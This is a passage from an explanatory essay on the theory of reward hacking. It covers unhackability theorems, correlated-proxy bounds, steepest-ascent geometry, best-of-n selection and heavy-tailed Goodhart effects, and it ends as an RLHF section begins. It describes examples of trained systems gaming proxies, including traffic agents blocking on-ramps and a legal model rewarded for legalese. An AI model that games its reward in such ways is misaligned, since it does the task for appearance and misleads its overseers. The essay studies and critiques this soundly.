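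This is nearly enough to prove the result for policies that can remember the past, which the literature calls non-stationary. Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, are unhackable and neither is trivial.

1. Some policy is best on both measures. If none were, a policy that was best on R₁ and a policy that was best on R₂ would form a backwards pair. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst on both.
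2. Let the agent toss a weighted coin at the start, follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ, and stick with the result. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise in a straight line from their lowest value to their highest.
3. Take any other policy π. Some value of λ, call it α, gives a mixture with the same return as π on R₁. Some value β does the same on R₂.
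4. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.7, the mixture with λ = 0.5 beats π on R₁ and loses to it on R₂. That is a backwards pair. The same thing happens whenever α and β differ.
5. So α and β must be equal for every policy. Every policy then lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both measures, and the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

The robot example fails at step 4. Cleaning only the kitchen is 0% of the way up the proxy scale but a third of the way up the true one. A robot that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6, and otherwise does nothing, is a sixth of the way up both scales. It scores higher than the kitchen-only robot on the proxy reward (0.33 against 0) but lower on the true reward (0.5 against 1).

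### Theorem 1 and its reach

A **stationary** policy depends only on the current state, so it can't flip a coin once and follow the result from then on. In Skalse and colleagues' example of a hallway, mixing "always go left" with "always go right" should mean picking one direction at random and keeping to it. But a stationary policy that mixes the two must choose again at every step, so it wanders back and forth. The mixing argument therefore doesn't work for stationary policies, and the proof of Theorem 1 uses geometry instead.

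Theorem 1 shows that if a set of policies contains an **open set**, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set of policies are equivalent on it. Containing an open set roughly means that the set includes some policy and every other policy with similar enough action probabilities.

To see why, plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Small adjustments to the action probabilities move the point a little way in every available direction. Because return is linear in the visit counts, each reward function is like a hillside with the same slope everywhere, and its contour lines are straight. Draw the contour of each reward function through one point. If the two lines cross, they cut the neighbourhood into four wedges, and in one of the wedges R₁ goes up while R₂ goes down. However small the open set is, it contains part of that wedge and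 therefore a backwards pair. So the contours must coincide, and the two slopes must run the same way. Since the slopes never change, agreement near one point means agreement everywhere. (With more than two dimensions the contours are planes, and the argument is the same.)

Equivalent reward functions can look different. A designer can add a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtract it when the agent leaves, and with the right discounting the ranking of policies stays the same. Apart from such harmless changes, the proxy has to match the true reward up to scale.

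The theorem makes no assumptions about the optimizer or how actions change the environment. It would therefore apply to a successor to deep learning as readily as to deep learning itself, provided that the system's situation fits a finite Markov decision process and the true objective is an expected sum of rewards. Skalse and colleagues list both restrictions among the limits of their work. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again by comparing the gradients of the two returns, a method that also covers errors in an agent's learned model of its environment.

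Corollary 2 shows that the theorem still applies under two restrictions meant to exclude policies that no competent learner would end up with. The first keeps only policies within some margin ε of the best return, however small the margin. The second keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take one action with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1.

The robot illustrates both. One policy cleans the attic and bedroom but skips the kitchen, for a proxy score of 2, the highest possible, and a true value of 2. Another cleans all three rooms but misses the attic one time in a hundred, for a proxy score of 1.99 and a true value of 2.99. Both are within 0.01 of the highest proxy score, but an optimizer that gained the last 0.01 could lose the owner 0.99 in true value. Cleaning the attic 99% of the time and always cleaning the kitchen are both nearly deterministic policies.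 The proxy again ranks them in the wrong order, but their true values are 0.99 and 1, so the mistake loses only 0.01. Corollary 2 establishes that both reversals exist but doesn't distinguish the large loss from the small one.

### Finite sets of policies

With a finite set of policies, however, Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that every true reward has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the true reward R₁ into its opposite, −R₁, which eventually reverses every strict comparison between policies. Since there are finitely many comparisons, there is a first moment at which a strict comparison becomes a tie, before any has reversed. The reward function at that moment treats two policies as equal that R₁ ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse any of R₁'s rankings.

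As originally published, the theorem required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on a single line. If the robot can only clean the kitchen or do nothing, any non-trivial proxy ranks those two plans either correctly, which makes it equivalent, or backwards, which makes it hackable. The same holds for any larger set of policies whose visit counts lie on one line. The paper calls this a minor oversight that leaves the broader conclusions intact, which seems right, since few realistic sets of policies lie on a line.

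The difference between finite and infinite policy sets matters less than it seems to. A digital system stores its parameters in a fixed number of bits, so it can implement only finitely many policies. Taken literally, Theorem 1 therefore applies to no computer that anyone could build, while Theorem 2 applies to all of them, including those built under a successor paradigm.

Theorem 2 shows only that *some* unhackable proxy exists. The designer's own proxy may not be one, and the proof constructs its proxy from the true reward, which the designer couldn't write down. The permitted error can also be tiny. Suppose the robot can set the probability of cleaning each room in steps of 1/N, and the proxy values the attic and bedroom correctly but gets the value of the kitchen wrong by an amount e. The proxy and the true reward are then unhackable exactly when e is at most 1/N, because when two policies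 have different true values, those values differ by at least 1/N, while the error can shift the proxy's comparison between them by as much as e.

With N = 1 the robot is deterministic and e can be as large as 1, which is why ignoring the kitchen did no harm in the table. If the robot can set probabilities in steps of a half, the limit on e falls to 0.5. With steps of a hundredth it is 0.01, and with 65,536 steps, which 16 bits allow, it is about 0.000015. When the steps are this small, the finite set of policies behaves almost like the infinite set in Theorem 1.

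Even for deterministic policies, a designer can't choose freely which distinctions to drop. Suppose the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter as long as the other two rooms are clean. Because the robot's score is the sum of the rooms' rewards, the attic's reward must be zero, so the attic doesn't matter in any plan. Skalse and colleagues also work through an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Of the 24 possible strict rankings of those policies, there are only 12 that some reward function can produce, and making three policies tie forces the fourth to tie with them.

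### From "rare" to "will happen"

Unhackable proxies are rare. Outside the smallest environments, a designer who sets the weights by judgement will almost certainly miss the exact proportions that Theorem 1 requires. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any set of policies containing an open set, a non-trivial proxy must misorder some pair of policies unless it is equivalent to the true reward. We can infer little from this about how bad the disagreements are or how often they arise in training, so it doesn't establish that the resulting system will game its proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, leans towards that conclusion when it credits Skalse and colleagues with the view that most practical reward functions "are hackable to some degree". But their definition has no degrees, and they didn't survey practical reward functions.

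A proxy can be hackable even when its disagreement with the true reward is negligible. If it overvalues the kitchen by 0.0001 and is otherwise perfect, it is hackable once the robot can choose its probabilities freely, though no two policies it misorders differ by more than 0.0001 in true value. A proxy that rewards the robot for flooding the house is hackable too. Skalse and colleagues suggest a more forgiving definition that would count a misordering only if the true values differ by more than some ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adopts a similar relaxation for its own setting and says that small, rare reversals are unlikely to pose meaningful safety concerns.

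The definition also treats a bad policy with a high proxy score the same as a very good policy with a low one, although optimizing the proxy favors only the first. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot is learning to wash dishes. Solving climate change would score badly on dishwashing and very well on human values, so that pair of reward functions is hackable, but nobody worries that the robot will learn to do this during training. Skalse and colleagues do worry about *simple* policies with a low proxy score and a high true value. An agent might find one early in training, which would lead its designers to trust the proxy, and then move away from it as the proxy score kept rising.

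Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) make practical use of this asymmetry in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method collects preferences between the behaviour a proxy produces and that of a reference policy, then uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. When the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one. They argue that correcting a few transitions (steps from one state to the next) may be enough to recover the best policy, even if the original proxy produced a terrible one. On their benchmarks, which used simulated preferences, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. A repaired proxy would almost certainly still be hackable by the strict definition, since it only has to be right about the behaviour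 that optimization makes likely.

Which behaviour that is depends on the search, and Theorem 1 assigns no probabilities to searches or to reward functions. A training run passes through a sequence of policies or, in an idealized version, a continuous curve of them. A curve contains no open set unless the space of policies has only one dimension, so the theorem doesn't show that the run visits a backwards pair. An infinite set that contains no open set may or may not contain a backwards pair, and Skalse and colleagues give an example of each.

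*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the definition to such a curve for language models trained with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers along with the correct ones. The proxy is the proportion of answers the checker accepts, and the true reward is the proportion that are correct. Suppose training raises correct answers from 40% to 50% of the total and wrongly accepted ones from 5% to 20%. There is no backwards pair, because acceptance and correctness both rose, even though the share of accepted answers that are wrong grew from 11% to 29%. If correct answers then fall to 45% while wrongly accepted ones reach 35%, acceptance has risen from 70% to 80% and correctness has fallen. That is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, even if correctness later recovers.

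Experiments also show that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built imperfect proxies for several environments and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. If any imperfect proxy were enough to cause hacking, it should have occurred in all nine. Other researchers have measured how often stronger optimization backfires in randomly generated environments.

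Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, where they write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call for extensive empirical work on what makes hacking likely or severe. Elsewhere they are less careful, concluding that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If a proxy is hackable, the way it ranks policies can't by itself guarantee safety, but a designer may still get a guarantee from something else, such as a limit on how far the optimizer goes.

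It is still reasonable to want the strict guarantee, because reinforcement learning is unpredictable and a better optimizer can suddenly find a different kind of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, that learned to cartwheel and moved so much faster than earlier versions that it broke the simulator. An unhackable proxy would be safe whatever behaviour the optimizer found. Theorem 1 rules out that guarantee for almost every proxy, which is a good reason to watch a new kind of optimizer closely but not enough to predict that it will game its proxy.

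### Net loss against a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a definition met by nearly every proxy can't pick out what people mean by reward hacking. They also point out that a definition should exclude absurd proxies. Optimizing the negative of the true reward will make things worse, but nobody would say the agent had found a loophole, because the negative was never a sensible proxy.

In their own definition, the base policy represents the kind of behaviour the designer had in mind. A reward function is a **correlated proxy** if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy gets, and the proxy is hackable if this happens for some policy that *maximizes* it.

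The cleaning robot shows how much the two definitions differ. The true reward is still [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is still [1, 1, 0], and the base policy cleans each room with probability 0.5. The correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.82, and the base policy's true return is 1.5. Every policy that maximizes the proxy cleans the attic and bedroom, so its true return is at least 2. The proxy is therefore not hackable under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, although it is under that of Skalse and colleagues.

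Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. In one, a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimized average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher numbers are better in every row, but the scales differ between rows.

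| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty for leaving the base policy's territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot trained on human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

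Optimizing the proxy alone produced a net loss in all five environments, but the researchers chose environments already known for reward hacking, so this doesn't show how common net loss is. The last column uses the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer who couldn't see the true reward would have to guess. Still, the same imperfect proxies led to improvements when the optimizer stayed close enough to familiar behaviour.

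A theorem in the paper explains why this can work. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy, with 0 for no departure. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

For example, if r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.4 and χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If the proxy gain is 0.5 but χ² is 1, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees a true gain. A designer can therefore be sure of avoiding a net loss in a region near the base policy, even though Theorem 1 implies that there are misordered pairs throughout that region, because even a small neighbourhood of the base policy contains an open set.

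The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. Suppose the base policy always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic and bedroom 90% of the time each, for a true return of 2.8. The kitchen is always clean under this policy, so the proxy that ignores it correlates perfectly with the true reward. Yet a robot can maximize that proxy by cleaning only the attic and bedroom, for a true return of only 2. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train policies against the worst true reward that the measured correlation allows. They note that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so the true reward can be arbitrarily bad there.

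## How often stronger optimization makes things worse in reinforcement learning

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but their proof doesn't show how often training encounters such a pair. To estimate this, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments, gave each one a true reward and a series of imperfect proxies, and gradually increased the optimization pressure on each proxy. The true return ended below its peak in 19.3% of cases. They also explained why such drops happen, and their explanation applies more widely than the percentage.

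### Why the true return can turn downwards

As before, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points fill a **polytope**, a shape with flat faces and straight edges. Its corners are deterministic policies. It has faces because visit counts can't fall below zero, so a policy on a face never takes some action in some state. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its return rises fastest. The angle between two of these directions, measured within the polytope, is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

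Karwowski and colleagues assume that the optimizer follows the path of **steepest ascent**, always moving in the available direction that raises the proxy return fastest. They expect most training methods to follow roughly this path.

In two dimensions, the polytope is like the floor of a room. Suppose the proxy return rises fastest to the north, and the true return rises fastest 50° east of north. An agent starts in the middle of the room and walks north. Each metre raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by cos 50°, or 0.64. Then the agent reaches a slanting wall, whose outward perpendicular points 30° east of north. It can still gain proxy return by sliding along the wall, 60° west of north, but each metre now raises the proxy return by only 0.5. The agent is now moving at 110° to the direction in which the true return rises fastest, so each metre also lowers the true return by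 0.34.

The table shows how the result changes if the true reward points somewhere else and the proxy and the wall stay the same.

| Direction of the true reward | Change in true return per metre, walking north | Change in true return per metre, along the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 50° east of north | +0.64 | −0.34 |
| 20° east of north | +0.94 | +0.17 |
| 50° west of north | +0.64 | +0.98 |

The true return can fall along the wall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the wall's perpendicular, which is 30° here. A large angle doesn't guarantee a fall, though. In the last row, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is the same as in the first row, but the true return rises as the agent moves along the wall.

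A real polytope has many faces, and the path may turn at one after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The path therefore bends further and further from the proxy's direction, so a smaller error in the proxy is enough to make the true return fall. They use this to explain why drops in true return become more likely as optimization pressure rises.

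They measure a drop as the highest true return reached at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure, with returns rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. A drop can therefore occur without a net loss from the starting policy. If the agent in the first row walks one metre to the wall and one metre along it, its true return peaks at 0.64 above the start and ends at 0.30 above it, which is a drop but not a net loss. If it slides three metres along the wall instead, it ends 0.38 below the start, which is also a net loss.

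### The experiment

The environments came from a few families:

- **Grids** from 2×2 to 14×14 squares, in which the agent moves or waits and two opposite corners end the run. Some of them had a penalty-free path to the goal.
- **Cliffs**, which are grids with a heavily penalized bottom row and a 50% chance of slipping for an agent that walks beside it.
- **Random environments** with 2 to 512 states and 2 to 4 actions, in which chance fixed where each action leads.
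- **Trees**, in which each action leads down a branch, and half of the final branches loop back to the root.

For each environment, the researchers drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true reward. They then made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the proxies ranged from near agreement with the true reward to almost none. The researchers also varied the discount factor and the share of rewards set to zero. They applied optimization pressure in two ways, including the bonus for random behaviour described earlier, and which one they used made little difference. This gave 30,400 data points, and the true reward fell in 19.3% of them.

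Karwowski and colleagues describe these drops as "common (albeit not universal)", which is fair. In their introduction, they claim that drops occur "with high probability", which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one case in five.

Follow-up experiments on random environments tested what makes drops larger. The angle between proxy and true reward mattered most, with a correlation of 0.29, and the number of states made no significant difference. Drops were smaller for short-sighted agents, but the effect is tiny. On the fitted line, the average drop grows from about 0.3% of the range of true returns when the discount factor is near 0 to about 1% when it is near 1, and the discount factor accounts for only about half a percent of the variation. The discount factor belongs to the environment and applies to the true return as well as to the proxy, so each agent was as short-sighted as its owner.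 The experiments therefore didn't test whether an owner who cares about the distant future would do better with a short-sighted agent.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable but only a fifth of cases showed a drop

The floor plan shows how the two results fit together. When the true reward points 50° east of north, any move between 40° and 90° west of north raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such moves are possible throughout the room, but an agent walking north doesn't make one until a wall turns it that way. The proxy is therefore hackable because of moves available anywhere in the room, even if the agent's path includes none of them and the true return never drops.

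The other 80.7% of cases weren't all successes. Even without a drop, optimization can end far short of the best policy or achieve nothing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a failure that a count of drops would miss, in which a legal reasoning model was trained with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legalese. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

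### Why the 19.3% doesn't carry over

The 19.3% figure is an average over environments that the researchers chose. Random environments supplied about 35% of the data points, each of the three kinds of grid about 17%, and trees about 13%. These shares reflect how many sizes and settings the researchers tried in each family, not how often similar environments occur in practice. Suppose, hypothetically, that drops had occurred in 10% of the random environments and 24.4% of the others. Doubling the share of random environments would then have lowered the overall figure from 19.3% to about 14%.

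The choice of proxies matters at least as much. A proxy that a designer writes may be accurate for familiar behaviour but badly wrong about one exploit, and a blend of the true reward with an unrelated one isn't much like that. Different proxies give very different rates. Pan and colleagues, for example, built their proxies by hand and found reward hacking in more than half of the settings.

Readers raised related objections in the comments on Karwowski and colleagues' blog post about the work. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that proxies fail because they don't generalize, not because they are slightly inaccurate. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility *everywhere*, then maximizing it gives a result within 2ε of the best possible, because the option with the highest proxy score is scored at most ε too high and the truly best option at most ε too low. The bounty on cobras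 failed because, once people started breeding cobras, it no longer matched what the authorities wanted.

One of the paper's authors replied that the angle between reward functions gives equal weight to every state and action, including those an agent doesn't normally visit or take. Two reward functions can therefore look close under ordinary behaviour and still be far apart by this measure. This answers the mathematical part of the objection, but it also means that nobody can determine the angle from a system's ordinary behaviour. Another commenter called uniformly random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption" and doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent at all.

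We can't yet estimate how often true return would drop under a successor paradigm, because nobody knows which environments and proxies its designers will use. The rate could be well above or below 19.3%. The geometric explanation is easier to transfer. If the new system's situation fits a finite Markov decision process and its optimizer roughly climbs the proxy return, its true return can start to fall for the same reason. Whether it does depends on the angle between the proxy and true rewards and on the boundaries of the feasible region.

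### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also leads to a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Optimization should then stop before the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × (proxy gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction).

On the floor plan with θ = 50°, the threshold is sin θ = 0.77. Walking north gains 1 per metre, so the agent continues until it reaches the wall. Sliding along the wall would gain only 0.5 per metre, so it stops there. If the designer could narrow θ to 20°, the threshold would be 0.34 and the agent could safely continue along the wall, as the second row of the table shows.

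Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step fails this test exactly when it would lower the return under some reward function within θ of the proxy. So if the true reward function is within θ of the proxy, the true return can't drop before the stopping point. If the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, as in steepest ascent, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true return of any point on the path.

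The rule eliminated every drop in the experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The median loss was about 0.1% in random environments and over 42% on the cliffs. The last row of the table shows how such losses arise. The agent stops at the wall because the true reward might point east. It actually points west, so the agent misses the largest gains by stopping.

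To use the rule, a designer needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments, and a trustworthy upper limit on the angle θ. If the limit is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The researchers knew the angle because they had made both reward functions. A designer would have to estimate it, for example by asking experts to judge the true reward in a sample of cases. Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a procedure in which training pauses whenever the rule's stopping condition is met, then resumes with a better proxy. This procedure reaches the best policy if the angle keeps shrinking towards zero. It works only if someone can keep supplying better information about the true objective.

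### A theorem about picking the best of many answers

An optimizer can also select among a model's answers without changing the model. In **best-of-n** sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question, a proxy scores them, and the user sees only the top-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about such methods called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

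The theorem requires a method with a single setting that shifts probability steadily towards answers with higher proxy scores as it rises. Best-of-n is such a method, with n as the setting. Each answer the model might give has a rank u by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The chance that best-of-n picks an answer with a rank near u is proportional to nuⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as n grows. According to the theorem, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point as the setting rises.

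This allows four shapes, all of which Khalaf and colleagues list. The table gives an invented example of each. The numbers are the chance that the selected answer is good.

| Which answers are good | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance rises evenly from 20% at the lowest rank to 80% at the highest | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | Steady benefit |
| Those ranked between 0.5 and 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.04 | Rise, then fall |
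| Those ranked below 0.5 or above 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | Fall, then rise |
| Chance falls evenly from 80% to 20% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.21 | Steady harm |

Only the second row matches what the paper calls reward hacking. In the first row, a fifth of the proxy's very highest-scoring answers are bad, yet selecting harder on that proxy never hurts. So despite its name, the theorem doesn't show that reward hacking is inevitable. It shows only that if the true reward rises and then falls, it won't recover. The abstract goes further and calls a rise followed by a decline "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms".

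Steady benefit isn't a contrived case either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes selection by a checker that accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes gets it wrong. The chance of selecting a correct answer never falls as the number of samples grows, and it levels off at the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The chance of success is 36% with one sample, 76% with four and about 86% with sixteen or more. One selected answer in seven will be wrong however many the model writes.

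Even the claim of a single turning point is too strong. The theorem is supposed to hold for any bounded true reward, but suppose the good answers are those with a proxy rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or in the top 1%. The chance of selecting a good answer then rises from 0.41 for n = 1 to 0.63 for n = 4, falls to 0.33 for n = 16, and rises again to 0.48 for n = 64 and 0.95 for n = 300. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the average true reward, plotted against proxy rank, turns at most once, as it does in every row of the table.

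The correction matters for HedgeTune, the algorithm the paper proposes, which looks for the n at which the expected true reward stops changing. If there are two turning points, it could choose the trough instead of the peak. HedgeTune also needs true reward scores for a sample of answers, much as the early-stopping rule needs a limit on θ. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, which served as the true reward. Where the true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found a good stopping point. Where a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

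The theorem also doesn't show how to tell steady benefit from a rise that hasn't peaked. Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy rank, except that the top one in ten thousand answers are worthless. The chosen answer's expected true value climbs from 0.50 with one sample to 0.98 with 64, then falls to 0.37 with 10,000. A developer who stopped testing at 64 samples would see only improvement.

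## When extreme scores come from error: results about tails

Several theorems deal directly with the very top of a proxy's ranking, where strong selection finds its winners. They write the proxy M as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal, meaning the true objective, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy or error. Imagine a large pool of candidates, such as answers, plans or trained networks, each with its own G and ξ. The optimizer keeps every candidate whose proxy score is above a threshold m, and a higher threshold means more optimization pressure. The theorems describe what happens to the average goal of the survivors as m rises.

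This model doesn't include a learning algorithm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that their results may apply to essentially any algorithm, "even without machine learning", and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) claim the same generality in their title, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. The deductive route seems to need this generality, but the theorems' conclusions still depend on the pool, and the pool depends on how the AI is built. One of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples is a pool of neural networks after 100,000 steps of gradient training. A different way of building AI would produce a pool with different goals and errors, for which the theorems could imply the opposite conclusion.

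### Light and heavy tails

The answer depends largely on the **tail** of the error, which is how quickly the chance of a large error shrinks as "large" gets larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition. A distribution is **heavy-tailed** if, for every t > 0,

eᵗˣ × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞,

so that the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is **light-tailed**. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a light tail. So does the exponential distribution, though only just. A power law has a heavy tail.

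| Chance of a value above | Normal, variance 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 148 | 1 in 125 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 4 × 10⁸⁸ | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 8,000 |

The tail also affects how a large total is likely to be divided between its parts. If two independent normal values add up to 10, they are probably both near 5, because an even split is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. If two values from the power law add up to 10, a split of 9 and 1 is about 60 times as likely as 5 and 5. A very high proxy score is a large total of goal and error. Both are usually high if both have light tails, but if the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed, the error usually accounts for nearly all of the score.

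### Normal errors do little harm

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the goal and an independent error, both normal with mean 0, and that the goal has variance 4 and the error variance 1. A candidate with a proxy score of m then has an expected goal of 0.8m, because the goal supplies four-fifths of the variance in the scores. About one candidate in 260,000 scores above 10, and the average goal of those candidates is about 8.4. Picking the same number of candidates by the goal itself would give an average of about 9.4. Selecting by the imperfect proxy achieves nearly 90% of that, and the average goal keeps rising as the threshold rises. This is the regressional Goodhart effect, which causes a shortfall but no net loss.

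Meanwhile, the correlation between proxy and goal falls from 0.89 in the whole pool to 0.53 in the top 1% and 0.37 among candidates above 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that it goes to zero extremely slowly, and they count this as a very weak form of Goodhart's law. The correlation falls because the selected candidates have nearly the same proxy score, so the remaining differences in proxy score explain little of the variation in the goal. Anyone who used the correlation to decide when to stop optimizing would stop too early.

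### Heavy-tailed errors undo the optimizer's work

A simpler pool shows the effect of a heavier tail. Half the candidates are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), and the errors follow one of the three distributions above, independently of the goal. The table gives the percentage of survivors that are good.

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
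| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 73% | 51% |

To pass a threshold of 10, a good candidate needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10. With normal errors, the good candidate is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. Under the power law, the advantage is already small at 10, and at a threshold of 100 a good candidate is only 3% more likely to pass than a bad one, so passing depends almost entirely on luck.

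Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that goal and error are independent, the goal has a finite average, and the error has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. Then the expected goal returns to its unoptimized average as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but on the scale of outcomes used here it is a shortfall. It is a net loss only for someone who was already benefiting from moderate selection. They also prove a favourable counterpart. If the error is independent of the goal, the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and the goal has no upper limit, then the expected goal rises without limit.

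The table's exponential column shows El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak form, in which raising the threshold makes no difference after the initial gain. The power-law column shows their strong form, in which raising it does harm because the correlation between score and goal among the survivors has turned negative. Above a threshold of 10, the bad survivors have an average score of 15 and the good ones 14.5. Bad candidates need a larger error to pass the threshold, and when a power-law error exceeds a given level, the average excess is proportional to that level, so the bad survivors end up further above the threshold. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that this correlation can get as low as about −0.5, even when the errors are small overall.

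But heavy-tailed errors aren't always harmful. If the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates approaches 1, because the most extreme scores then come from extraordinarily good candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal in the whole pool. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping nearly half of the candidates. The rule comes from the case of a bounded goal with a power-law error, and it is far too cautious elsewhere. In the normal example, the correlation is 0.89, so by the rule, keeping less than the top 50% could be counterproductive, yet the top 1% have an average goal of 4.8, against 0 for the pool. Even when they gave the goal a power-law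 tail too, the harm began only after much stronger selection than the rule suggests.

The worst case drops the assumption that error is independent of the goal. If the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, the expected goal can fall without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. For example, one candidate in a thousand in the power-law pool might be a disaster worth −100, whose error exceeds x with probability 1/x² instead of 1/x³. Severe loss then takes a great deal of selection. The disasters hardly ever survive at moderate thresholds, but they make up more than half of the survivors when the optimizer keeps one candidate in a billion.

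El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy-tailed errors are likely when an algorithm changes the environment it works in. They simulated a recommender whose user's tastes drift towards whatever it has shown before, and a pre-deployment test that underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the correlation between test score and true satisfaction was 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest test score had a true score of only 986. They don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows how a feedback loop can make a proxy that looks good on average fail when it is used to pick the best setting.

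### Why staying close to a base policy doesn't prevent it

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for departing from the base model. The usual penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

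where Q(x) is the base model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) is the trained model's. The idea is that a model that still behaves much like its base can't do much to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

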